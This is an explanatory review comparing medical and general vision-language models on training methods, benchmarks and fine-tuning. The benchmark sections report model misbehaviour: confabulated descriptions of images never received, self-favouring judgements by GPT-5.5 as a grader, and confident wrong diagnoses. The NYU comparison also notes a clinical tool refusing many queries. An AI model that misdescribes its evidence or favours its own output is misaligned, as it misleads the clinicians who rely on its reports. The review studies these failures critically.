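# Medical foundation models and general multimodal models compared: data, adaptation cost and transparency in clinical use

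## What are medical foundation models and general multimodal models?

A foundation model is an AI model that developers train once on broad data and then reuse or adapt for many tasks. In medical imaging, those tasks include finding a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray, grading diabetic eye disease from a retinal photograph, and drafting a radiology report. A hospital or company can build software for such a task on a medical model, such as MedGemma or BiomedCLIP, which developers trained, or trained further, mainly for medical use. It can also use a general model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Google's Gemini and Gemma 3, which developers trained mainly on non-medical material.

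The most capable general models at any given time are called frontier models. Their makers usually keep them closed and sell access over the internet. MedGemma and Gemma 3 have open weights, which means anyone can download their parameters and run the models locally, even if the training data are not public. Most of the models discussed here are vision-language models (VLMs), which process images and text together.

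Both kinds get their broad abilities from pretraining. A model begins as a large set of random numbers, called weights, and pretraining adjusts them until the model does well at an exercise whose answers come with the data. *Foundation models for radiology* (De Almeida, Cerdá Alberich and colleagues, 2025) lists several such exercises: predicting the report that goes with a scan, filling in patches removed from an image, or producing similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image. None of these needs a radiologist to label anything, which is useful because labels are scarce in medical AI. A pretrained model typically needs fewer labelled examples to learn a specific task than a model that starts from random weights.

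### Contrastive models: matching images to captions

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, set the pattern for contrastive VLMs. For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images with their captions from the internet. They first trained a model to predict the words of each caption, but it learned slowly. When they trained it to match captions to images instead, it learned to recognise everyday objects about four times as efficiently as with even a simplified form of word prediction.

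An image encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a text encoder does the same for each caption. The similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 when they point in the same direction. Comparing every image with every caption in a batch of N pairs gives N × N similarities, of which N belong to true pairs. Training raises those N similarities and lowers the rest. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each contained more than a billion mismatched pairs.

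For image *i*, with *s* for similarity and *t* for a scaling factor that the model also learns, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

$$\ell_i=-\ln\frac{e^{t\,s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{t\,s_{ij}}}$$

The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption. CLIP makes the same calculation for each caption across the images and averages the two. Here is an invented batch of three pairs:

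| Image | "Collapsed lung" | "Normal chest X-ray" | "Healthy retina" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray with a collapsed lung | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Normal chest X-ray | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Photograph of a retina | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

With *t* at 10, the top row becomes e⁵, e⁴·⁵ and e¹, or about 148, 90 and 2.7. The right caption gets a probability of 148/241, or 62%, and the loss is 0.49. For the retina image, the right caption gets 99% and the loss is 0.01. The model therefore learns almost entirely from the two chest X-rays, whose images and captions are similar. Such similar pairs are common in a batch of radiology images and presumably rare in a batch of web pictures, which is one reason to expect medical pretraining to matter. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the radiology AI company Harrison.ai uses this effect deliberately.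 Its developers write wrong descriptions that sound almost right but differ clinically, and make them harder to tell from the right ones as training goes on.

Google's SigLIP changes the arithmetic. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, treat every pairing as a separate yes/no question:

$$\ell_{ij}=-\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_{ij}(t\,s_{ij}+b)}}$$

Here *z* is 1 for a true pair and −1 for a false one, and *b* is a learned offset. Training starts with *t* at 10 and *b* at −10, so the collapsed lung image and its own caption score 10 × 0.50 − 10 = −5, a probability of 0.7%. The probability starts low because almost all pairings in a batch are false. SigLIP doesn't need a total over the whole batch, which saves memory. It clearly outperformed the CLIP-style loss at batch sizes below 16,000 pairs, but the gap closed at larger sizes. Both methods assume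 that one image's caption is wrong for every other image. Zhai and colleagues call this assumption noisy, and it suits radiology poorly because two normal chest X-rays can have interchangeable reports.

### Generative models: answering in words

A contrastive model can rank captions but cannot write one. Generative VLMs can, because they attach a vision encoder to a language model. The encoder, often one from CLIP or SigLIP, converts the image into vectors. A projector, a small connecting module, translates those vectors into the form in which the language model receives words. The language model then reads image and question as one sequence and writes its answer piece by piece. In Gemma 3 the picture takes up 256 places in that sequence, according to Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?*

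Encoders of this kind are built for colour photographs, so medical images have to be converted to the same format. A CT slice has no colour but a very wide range of densities. MedGemma's developers therefore make three versions of each slice, with the contrast set for bone and lung, for soft tissue and for brain, and load them into the red, green and blue channels.

### Three routes to a medical model

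Training from scratch starts with random weights and uses medical data throughout. Few well-known VLMs are trained entirely this way, because developers often reuse at least one component, such as an image encoder already trained on ordinary photographs. BiomedCLIP comes close, with training on 15.3 million figures and captions from biomedical articles.

Continued pretraining takes a finished general model and trains it further on data that includes medical material. The best-documented example is MedGemma, which Google built on Gemma 3. Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues describe its training in *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (2026). They first retrained the vision encoder on a mixture in which medical data had a weight of only 2%. The rest was SigLIP's original training data, kept to preserve the encoder's general skills. They then retrained the language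 model to work with the altered encoder, using about 12% medical data. In the last stage, post-training, they trained the model to imitate a larger model's answers to medical questions, then trained it on medical images with rewards for good answers. Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) lists more than 33 million medical image-text pairs, of which all but 635,000 were small patches of tissue slides.

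Instruction tuning, the cheapest route, uses example conversations to teach an existing general VLM to follow medical requests. *LLaVA-Med* (2023), whose subtitle describes training "in One Day", used conversations that GPT-4 generated from text alone. The review *Vision-Language Models for Medical Report Generation and Visual Question Answering* (2024) describes two training stages. The developers first trained only the projector on 600,000 image-caption pairs, keeping everything else frozen. They then trained the projector and the language model together on questions and answers about 60,000 images. The developers acknowledged that the model still made things up and was weak at in-depth reasoning.

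Some developers combine the routes. Harrison.Rad 1.5 was built by adapting a ready-made language model to radiology reports, training a vision encoder on about six million image-report examples, and finally training the model on clinical conversations.

Because many medical models descend from general ones, or share their design, researchers can compare them in matched pairs and so isolate the effect of medical training. Zhong and colleagues assembled the following pairs, among others:

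| Design | General model | Medical counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | CLIP | BiomedCLIP |
| Contrastive | SigLIP | MedSigLIP (MedGemma's encoder) |
| Generative | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-Med |
| Generative | Qwen2.5-VL | Lingshu |
| Generative | Gemma 3 | MedGemma |

The version of MedSigLIP in this comparison has 878 million parameters and the version of SigLIP has 203 million, so a difference between them may reflect size as well as medical data.

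### Adapting a model and scoring it

Off-the-shelf use means running a model as released. With a contrastive model, the user writes a caption for each possible diagnosis and takes the one that best matches the image. With a generative model, the user asks for a diagnosis. A linear probe leaves the vision encoder unchanged and trains a simple classifier on its embeddings. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) also keeps the original weights fixed but trains small added matrices inside the model. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights, which allows the most adaptation but also requires the most computation.

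Researchers usually score diagnosis by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. They usually score question answering by accuracy, the share of correct answers. Guessing gives 50% on yes/no questions and 25% on questions with four options. Accuracy can mislead when a disease is rare. If 5% of patients are ill, software that calls every scan healthy is 95% accurate, but its AUROC is 50%. Many of MedGemma's results are F1 scores, which combine the share of true cases the model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. None of these scores measures whether using a model improves patients' health.

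### From single-task classifiers to MedGemma

Medical imaging AI developed as a collection of narrow tools, each built for a specific task with its own labelled data. By the time of the 2024 review *Medical AI and AI for Medical Sciences*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared more than 500 AI diagnostic devices, but only for a few tasks.

Medical researchers were early to train models on images and their accompanying text. ConVIRT, a 2020 method for medical images, used the contrastive exercise described above, and Radford and colleagues call CLIP a simplified version of it. CLIP was trained on far more data than ConVIRT, whose developers had between 100,000 and 200,000 images. In 2022, CheXzero applied the method to chest X-rays and learned from unlabelled reports to detect disease at what Mall and colleagues describe as expert level.

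In 2023 Moor and colleagues proposed "generalist medical AI" in *Nature*. The review *Challenges in AI-driven Biomedical Multimodal Data Fusion and Analysis* summarises their goal as a single model that can easily take on new tasks, accept and produce any combination of data types, and draw on medical knowledge. Three years after the proposal, another review, *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, reported only early signs of progress towards that goal.

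LLaVA-Med appeared in June 2023, and Google's Med-PaLM M followed a month later. *Towards Generalist Biomedical AI* (2023) presents Med-PaLM M as the first demonstration of a generalist biomedical AI system. The model handled 14 tasks, from reading images to genomics, with one set of weights. Radiologists found an average of 0.25 clinically significant errors in each chest X-ray report written by its best version. *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024) introduced Med-Gemini, a family of models built on Google's Gemini, and tested it on 25 tasks. *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024) added versions for two-dimensional images, three-dimensional scans and genetic risk scores. The three-dimensional version used Gemini's video encoder to read CT scans, treating the slices as video frames.

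MedGemma followed in 2025 with open weights, and at first handled only two-dimensional images. The Decoder reported that version 1.5 added three-dimensional CT and MRI. On 3 December 2026, Google announced MedGemma 2 as a model for building clinical tools "for servers or offline devices" (Mohta and Golden, *Introducing MedGemma 2*, 2026). It builds on the newer Gemma 4 and can call outside software, for instance to look up a patient's record or calculate a clinical score, according to *Google推出新一代醫療AI開放模型MedGemma 2 可查病歷、分析醫療影像 手機也能離線執行* (自由時報, 2026).

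The literature uses the word "generalist" inconsistently. Moor and colleagues and Med-PaLM M's developers use it for a medical model that covers many tasks, while Zhong and colleagues use it for a non-medical model. Mall and colleagues place Harrison.Rad, which reads only X-rays and mammograms, in a "generalist" tier. A claim that generalists beat specialists can therefore count for or against MedGemma, depending on the definition.

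### The dispute

Some researchers expect general models to replace medical ones. Among the imaging studies, Zhong and colleagues come closest to this view. They argue that a hospital with some of its own labelled images can adapt a strong general model with few resources and gain most of the benefit of medical pretraining. They also cite Vishwanath and colleagues, who found that frontier models outperformed specialised clinical tools on text questions. However, Zhong and colleagues still see a place for medical models where nobody can do the local training.

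Others hold that medical pretraining remains necessary. Mall and colleagues say that skill in radiology comes from large, clinically curated collections, "not general web data". They work for a company that builds its product on such a collection, so their claim needs independent evidence. Sellergren and colleagues argue more narrowly that medical pretraining helps most when labelled examples are few. If they are right, how much a hospital gains from it depends on how many labelled examples the hospital has.

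A third position is that the two kinds of model suit different uses. Sellergren and colleagues recommend a model like MedGemma to developers who need a version that never changes, low running costs, offline use or full control over adaptation. They concede that frontier models may be the better choice for developers who want the best broad performance and have no such constraints. On this view, the choice depends on more than accuracy, and developers can also use both, with a frontier model handling the conversation and calling a medical model to read the scan.

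## How well do general models do on medical tasks without medical training?

General models are strongest on written questions. Without further training, the best of them match products made for doctors and beat those products in some tests. They still do worse than radiologists on medical images, and some of their success on image questions comes from clues in the text.

### Written questions: frontier models against clinical tools

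The best-known comparison comes from NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested three frontier models against OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two services that answer doctors' questions. Both services use retrieval, which means that software searches a collection of medical texts and a language model writes an answer from the results. *Nature Medicine* published a revised version on 12 June 2026, with newer models and an additional test.

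The researchers drew 500 multiple-choice questions at random from MedQA, a public collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They drew another 500 items from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, in which each item has a scoring guide based on physicians' opinions. The additional test consisted of 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone had typed into the hospital's private installation of GPT during routine care. Twelve US physicians scored the answers to these from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. Three of them rated each answer, and none knew which system had written it. Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, an article for the German news site heise online, reported these final scores:

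| System | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google Search AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The frontier models' lead over the clinical tools varies a good deal. On MedQA, Claude got three more questions right than OpenEvidence, which could easily be chance, while Gemini got 39 more. On the real queries, the frontier models led the two clinical tools by 0.28 to 0.45 points. The free AI summary at the top of a Google search did about as well as the clinical tools. The physicians found no significant difference between systems in harmful or invented content.

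The study's *Peer Review File*, also released by *Nature Medicine*, contains the reviewers' objections and the researchers' replies, and gives some idea of why the clinical tools lost marks. OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, averaging 2.84. When the researchers sorted the physicians' comments on low-scoring answers by type of error, OpenEvidence accounted for 13 of the 18 complaints about disorganised answers and 12 of the 33 about missing safety information. Comments were optional, so these counts are only a rough guide.

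UpToDate drew about as many complaints as GPT-5.2 or Claude, but it refused to answer 19% of the queries, compared with 1–3% for the frontier models. If each refusal received the lowest mark, UpToDate's remaining answers averaged about 3.7, which is higher than Gemini's overall score. In that case, the answers it gave were good, and its weakness was the number of queries it refused.

### What the reviewers objected to

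One reviewer raised the problem of contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test questions. MedQA and HealthBench are public, and frontier models train on huge amounts of web text, so their training data may include both the questions and the answers. Another reviewer added that developers release new frontier models faster than new clinical tools. Newer models are more likely to have been trained on a public test, so scores on it partly reflect how new a model is.

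The reviewers also objected to how the researchers had graded the HealthBench answers. In the first version, GPT-4.1 was the only judge and GPT-5 scored highest. OpenAI made both models and the benchmark. The researchers replaced GPT-4.1 with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The grading no longer depended on one company's model, but the three judges were also the models that the study was testing. When the reviewer pointed this out, the researchers agreed to treat the physicians' ratings as the main evidence and HealthBench as a supplement.

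The 100 real queries were added in response to the first round of reviews. Nobody had published them, so no model could have learned the answers from the web. The frontier models still did better, so contamination probably doesn't explain their whole lead.

The reviewer also objected that the researchers had accessed the two groups of models differently. They sent questions to the frontier models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program query another directly and lets the user fix the model's settings. They typed questions to the clinical tools into a website, where hidden instructions or length limits may have changed the answers. The researchers replied that the clinical tools had no public API. The reviewer then suggested matching the length or format of the answers, but the researchers declined because they considered layout and length part of what a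 clinician gets from a product. Their choice is reasonable for helping a hospital decide which service to buy, but it makes the study less informative about the underlying models.

The physicians also disagreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.10 and 0.20. The researchers pointed out that 89–95% of paired scores were within one point of each other, but that is a loose standard on a four-point scale. Their better argument is that all 12 physicians individually ranked the frontier models above the clinical tools. With about 300 ratings per system, random disagreement largely averages out.

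If all the physicians share a preference, averaging their ratings does not remove it. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the study, raised this possibility in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, telling Spichak that this kind of overall rating favours frontier models because they are more fluent and conversational. She still considered the real queries the most compelling part of the study.

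### OpenEvidence's response

OpenEvidence asked *Nature Medicine* to retract the paper and apologise publicly. It alleged that the NYU researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest because they had asked for access to its API to power their own medical AI, and published the study after the company declined. Eric Oermann, the study's senior author, told Spichak that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its interests as the hospital and the journal required. The alleged conflict would give the researchers a motive for bias, but it would not explain why physicians who could not see the systems' names preferred the frontier models.

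OpenEvidence's technical criticisms largely repeat those of the reviewers. Kucharski recounts in *Benchmark bickering* that the company showed other language models common benchmark questions and concluded that they had already seen the answers. It also gave an example of a HealthBench item on which it scored 20% worse because its answer lacked a particular email header. Kucharski notes that OpenEvidence had announced a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam a year earlier. MedQA imitates that exam, so the company's objection to MedQA also weakens the claim it advertised.

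UpToDate objected that the sample was small and that nobody could reproduce the study. The researchers had released their scoring guide and some sample queries, but not the full set. Keeping a medical benchmark's questions private protects against contamination but prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are fair.

### A second study with the opposite result

Later that June, OpenEvidence came first in a study with many more physicians. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared its answers with those of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence during a single week. The judges were 149 physicians from 36 US states, each assessing questions in their own specialty. They saw two unlabelled answers side by side and chose the better one on five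 dimensions, with ties allowed.

The main measure was the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost:

| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 |

OpenEvidence had its largest lead, 38.8 points, in the quality of its sources. GPT-5.5 may have placed last partly because its answers were short. Its answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons, and physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate and more complete.

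The study's independence is also open to question. None of its authors work for OpenEvidence, and the statistician analysed the results with the systems' names hidden. But the company ran the survey and paid the physicians who took part. It emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 1.2% completed the evaluation. About half of the participants had an OpenEvidence account. OpenEvidence still led among those without an account, but by a smaller margin.

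The two studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of real queries | A hospital's GPT installation | OpenEvidence |
| Physicians | 12 | 149, matched by specialty |
| Task | Score each answer separately | Choose between two answers |
| Access to OpenEvidence | Website | API |
| Preferred system | Frontier models | OpenEvidence |

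In each study, the questions came from users of one kind of product, and that kind of product won. As an explanation, Feng and colleagues suggest that clinicians may use the two kinds of product for different purposes. For example, Adam Rodman, a doctor who directs AI programmes at a Boston medical education centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case.

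However, the choice of questions can't be the whole explanation. Feng and colleagues also had physicians compare answers to 187 questions from HealthBench, one of the benchmarks on which OpenEvidence had done badly in the NYU study. This time it led by a win difference of 14.1 points for accuracy. The two groups may have drawn different items, and OpenEvidence may have changed between the tests. But the biggest known difference is that the NYU study used AI judges with a scoring guide, while Feng and colleagues asked physicians to choose between two answers. Newer frontier models are unlikely to explain the result, because both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro.

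Feng and colleagues also tested how well AI judges can replace physicians by asking the three frontier models to repeat the physicians' comparisons without a scoring guide. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and its rankings had a slight negative correlation with the physicians' (−0.20). Combining the three models' judgements raised the correlation only to about zero (−0.07). This is a reason to give little weight to the NYU group's HealthBench scores. Still, the AI judges mostly agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, so their preference for their own answers did not determine which system came first.

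### Products are not the same as medical models

Neither study measures the effect of medical pretraining. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports that the makers of these clinical tools do not disclose which base model they use or how they trained it, so OpenEvidence and UpToDate could each be running a general model. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether a bad answer comes from the search, the instructions, the refusal policy or the language model. The frontier models could search the web in both studies, so they were not answering from memory alone.

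Feng and colleagues attribute OpenEvidence's lead to engineering for a particular group of users. If that is right, a company might get the same result by building a good search system around a general model. The NYU researchers suggest that larger training sets and faster development gave the frontier models their advantage, but they too acknowledge they can't establish the cause. Testing the value of medical pretraining would require comparing two otherwise matched models, one with it and one without, using the same search system and instructions.

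The two studies show that a frontier model is a strong competitor on everyday clinical questions, and that a product's medical label does not guarantee that it will do better. The evidence does not justify a general ranking of the two kinds of product. One reviewer of the NYU study mentioned NOHARM, a benchmark for the safety of medical recommendations, on which a specialised model narrowly beat the best general one. None of these tests measured patient outcomes, and Ghassemi told Spichak that there is not enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patients' health.

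### The same models do worse when a question includes an image

In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models on the January 2026 Spanish exams for entry to specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The exams mix written and image questions. The models were run with different settings, making 12 configurations, and the best one answered 94.8% of the 839 questions correctly. The models came out before the exams took place, so contamination is unlikely to explain this score.

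The models did reasonably well on questions with images, but worse than on other questions. Even when they received the image, their odds of answering correctly were about a third of their odds on other questions. For example, a model that gets 95% of the other questions right (odds of 19 to 1) would get about 86% of image questions right, which is nearly three times the error rate.

The difficulty of a question for human candidates correlated only moderately (0.40) with its difficulty for the models. A passing score is therefore weaker evidence of a model's ability than of a person's. Someone who passes a medical exam can probably handle easier problems in the same field, but the same can't be assumed of a model.

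### Radiology's Last Exam

Exam images are usually chosen to teach a point. To test harder cases, the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India built Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), whose first version contained 50 difficult X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. The lab kept the cases private, which limits contamination. In September 2025 every frontier model it tested did worse than radiologists in training. Two months later, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, reported these results:

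| Group or model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologists | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, through the API (average of three runs) | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, through the website | 51% |
| Radiology trainees | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |

The website version beat the trainees by only three of the 50 cases. The three API runs scored between 52% and 60%, a spread of four cases, so repeating the test can change the result by more than that lead. The jump from GPT-5 to Gemini 3 Pro is too large to dismiss as variation between runs, and it came from a new general model that the researchers had not adapted to radiology.

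The second version, released in 2026, also measures whether a model reports low confidence when it can't answer correctly. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the lab tested 16 models on 200 cases and asked them to rate their confidence from 0 to 4. A confident correct answer earns the full 10 points, a confident wrong answer loses 10, and "I don't know" scores zero, so the maximum total is 2,000.

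This scoring can give different scores to two models with the same number of correct diagnoses. For example, two models might each diagnose 120 of 200 cases correctly with full confidence. If the first confidently gives a wrong diagnosis for the other 80, it earns 1,200 points and loses 800, for a total of 400. If the second answers "I don't know" for those 80, it keeps all 1,200. In a hospital, the second model would leave 80 cases for a radiologist, while the first would produce 80 wrong reports that look as reliable as the correct ones.

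Human experts scored 988.7 points, while the highest-scoring model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. The gap in accuracy was much smaller. Gemini 3 Pro made the most correct diagnoses of any model and came close to the experts. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at recognising which cases to hand over to a radiologist. A hospital would therefore choose a different model depending on whether it wanted the most correct diagnoses, the fewest confident mistakes or the best handovers.

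The medical models tested in RadLE 2.0 did not do well. Like the open-weight general models, they gave a diagnosis for almost every case and were frequently wrong, often with medium or high confidence. The lab found that several models would have scored much higher if they had declined to answer more often. This is evidence that medical training does not by itself make a model more cautious. The result does not show that medical training is useless for reading images, because the frontier models are probably much larger than the medical ones and differ from them in many other ways.

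### How a model can answer without reading the image

GPT-5 got 30% on RadLE but 81% on image questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). One reason is that RadLE's cases are harder. Another is that a model can sometimes answer the NEJM questions without using the image, because they are multiple-choice, come with a written description of the patient, and in many cases have been online for years.

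At Microsoft Research, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, measured how often this happens. They gave six models questions from NEJM and from the medical journal *JAMA*, first with the image and then without it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | NEJM, with image | NEJM, no image | JAMA, with image | JAMA, no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 |
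| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 84.8 | 74.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 84.8 | 82.7 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 75.9 | 66.5 | 80.5 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 37.3 | 69.9 | 68.9 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 33.2 | 25.3 | 38.2 | 32.6 |

GPT-5 lost less than four points on the JAMA questions when it could not see the image, so it is a mistake to treat its score as a measure of image reading. The small drop isn't necessarily a fault in the model, because a good doctor could often make the diagnosis from the description alone if it included the patient's age, symptoms and blood tests.

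For a stricter test, the researchers selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. In some, the text was little more than a request for the diagnosis. Random guessing among the five options would score 20%. GPT-5 scored 66% with the image and 38% without it, so it kept nearly two-fifths of its margin over random guessing when it had only the text. Without the image, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored almost the same as GPT-5, but GPT-4o scored only 3% because it usually refused to answer. Those refusals counted as wrong answers, although refusing is the right response when the image is missing.

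To find out where the extra correct answers came from, the researchers replaced the wrong options with unrelated ones from other questions, a few at a time. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 38% to 20%, the level expected from guessing, once all four wrong options had been replaced. With the image, the same change raised its accuracy from 66% to 91%, because unrelated diagnoses are easy to rule out when the model can see the image.

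The fall to 20% means that the original wrong options had been helping the model. There are two likely reasons. The model may have seen the question during training and recalled the answer when it recognised the set of options, which is contamination. Or it may have learned which diagnoses examiners tend to list together and which of them is usually correct, a shortcut that works on the test but not on patients. The experiment can't distinguish between the two, but both cause the same problem in practice because a real scan doesn't come with five options.

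When the researchers also shuffled the order of the options, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell from 38% to 32%. They took this as a sign that it relied on the position of the answers. This is weaker evidence, because the drop is ten questions out of 175 and shuffling raised GPT-5's score by eight questions when it could see the image. The researchers thought the rise was probably due to chance or to the wrong options being less distracting with the image in view. The best argument for a real effect is that shuffling lowered the score of every model they tested this way when the image was missing.

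None of this proves that the models ignore an image when they have one. The most useful test of this used 40 questions whose answers depended on specific visual features. The researchers replaced each image with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct, and left the text unchanged. GPT-5's accuracy dropped from 83% to 52%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 81% to 48%.

Gu and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the models had learned to associate particular images with particular answers. But a model that did not use the images at all would have kept its old answers and scored close to zero. GPT-5 switched to the new correct answer about half the time, so it was using the images, though not reliably. The researchers also acknowledge that some replacement images may have been harder to interpret.

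The models' explanations are not a reliable check on their answers. When the researchers read the explanations, they found correct answers with descriptions of images the model had never received, and careful step-by-step arguments that started from features not in the picture. A clinician who trusts an answer because the explanation sounds right could be misled in either case.

The Spanish exams give some indication of how newer models perform on questions they can't have memorised. When García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón withheld the images, the odds of a correct answer on image questions were about a ninth of the odds on other questions, compared with a third when the images were supplied. A hypothetical model that gets 95% of the other questions right would therefore get about 68% of the image questions right without the images and 86% with them. So newer models benefit from seeing the images,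 but they can still answer many of these questions from the text alone.

### What carries over from text to images

General models do very well on exam questions with a detailed patient history because they can use medical knowledge, such as which diseases cause which symptoms, whether or not the question includes a scan. This knowledge helps less when the history is short and the diagnosis depends on what is visible in the image.

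General reasoning ability carries over to medical images only if the model first identifies the right finding. In a RadLE case of appendicitis, GPT-5 failed to find the appendix on the scan. It then compared two kinds of intussusception at length, in which one part of the bowel slides into another, considered Crohn's disease, and settled on the wrong diagnosis. Gemini 3 Pro found a swollen appendix in the right place and ruled out the alternatives in turn. GPT-5's ample medical knowledge and reasoning time could not make up for missing the appendix. A literature search would not have helped much either, since the search terms would have described the wrong disease.

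Research outside medicine suggests the same. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96–98% right on a single try. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all the models' remaining mistakes, and extra reasoning time helped much less with these than with text problems. Much of the recent progress on written questions may therefore do little for image reading.

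The jump from GPT-5 to Gemini 3 Pro on RadLE suggests that general models can improve at perception without medical pretraining. It is still uncertain whether they can overtake the best medical models on images. The medical models in RadLE 2.0 did badly, but Mall and colleagues report that Harrison.Rad 1.5 was the only system they tested to meet the pass standard in a simulation of the FRCR, the British qualifying exam for radiologists. They developed that model themselves. Its design and data both differ from its competitors', so even an independent test against a frontier model would not show how much of any performance gap came from medical pretraining.

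## Does medical pretraining still help once a general model is fine-tuned?

Medical pretraining clearly helps when a hospital uses a model as released. After fine-tuning, the advantage shrinks, and in some tests the general model does better. The outcome depends on the type of image and on how many labelled images the hospital has, but neither of the two main studies measured the effect of the number of labelled images in detail.

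### Why matched pairs are the right test

Comparing MedGemma 4B with Gemma 3 4B nearly isolates the effect of medical training, which comparisons with frontier models can't do. The two models share an architecture, and each has between four and five billion parameters. If MedGemma reads chest X-rays better, the extra medical training is the most likely reason.

Some pairs are less closely matched. MedSigLIP is larger than SigLIP, which favours the medical model, but a mismatch can also favour the general one. Zhong and colleagues place the general model BLIP-2, with 1.17 billion parameters, in the same family as BiomedCLIP, which has 196 million.

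In 2024, Jeong, Garg and colleagues compared medical models with the general models they were built on and found that most of the medical models did not consistently answer medical questions better. Their work predates MedGemma, so it provides little evidence about the current generation of models.

### MedGemma and Gemma 3 as released

Google's comparison of its own pair, by Sellergren and colleagues, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in October 2026. The chest X-ray scores below are F1 scores averaged over several findings, and the others are percentages of correct answers:

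| Test | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray (CheXpert) | 32.6 | 48.1 | 26.2 | 49.9 | 37.0 |
| Chest X-ray (ChestX-ray14) | 32.0 | 50.1 | 31.4 | 45.3 | 39.2 |
| Tissue samples | 37.1 | 69.8 | 42.2 | 71.6 | 42.7 |
| Skin photographs | 52.5 | 71.8 | 66.9 | 71.7 | 81.0 |
| Retinal photographs (EyePACS) | 14.4 | 64.9 | 20.3 | 75.3 | 27.7 |

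MedGemma beats its general counterpart in every row, but some rows are more informative than others. In the retinal test, the model assigns one of five grades of diabetic eye disease, so random guessing would score about 20%, and Gemma 3 4B scored below that. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report*, MedGemma had trained on nearly 200,000 labelled photographs from the same EyePACS collection, though not on the test images. The 50-point gap therefore mostly shows the effect of having learned this grading scale. The tissue and skin tests have the same problem, since Google trained MedGemma on other images from the same sources.

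The two chest X-ray tests are better evidence because MedGemma's medical training data included no images from either collection. The 4B version gained 15.5 points on CheXpert and 18.1 on ChestX-ray14. A larger general model did not help, as Gemma 3 27B scored lower than Gemma 3 4B on both tests. On skin photographs, the larger Gemma did much better than the smaller one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat both versions of MedGemma, likely because skin photographs, unlike X-rays, resemble the ordinary pictures that developers use to train general models.

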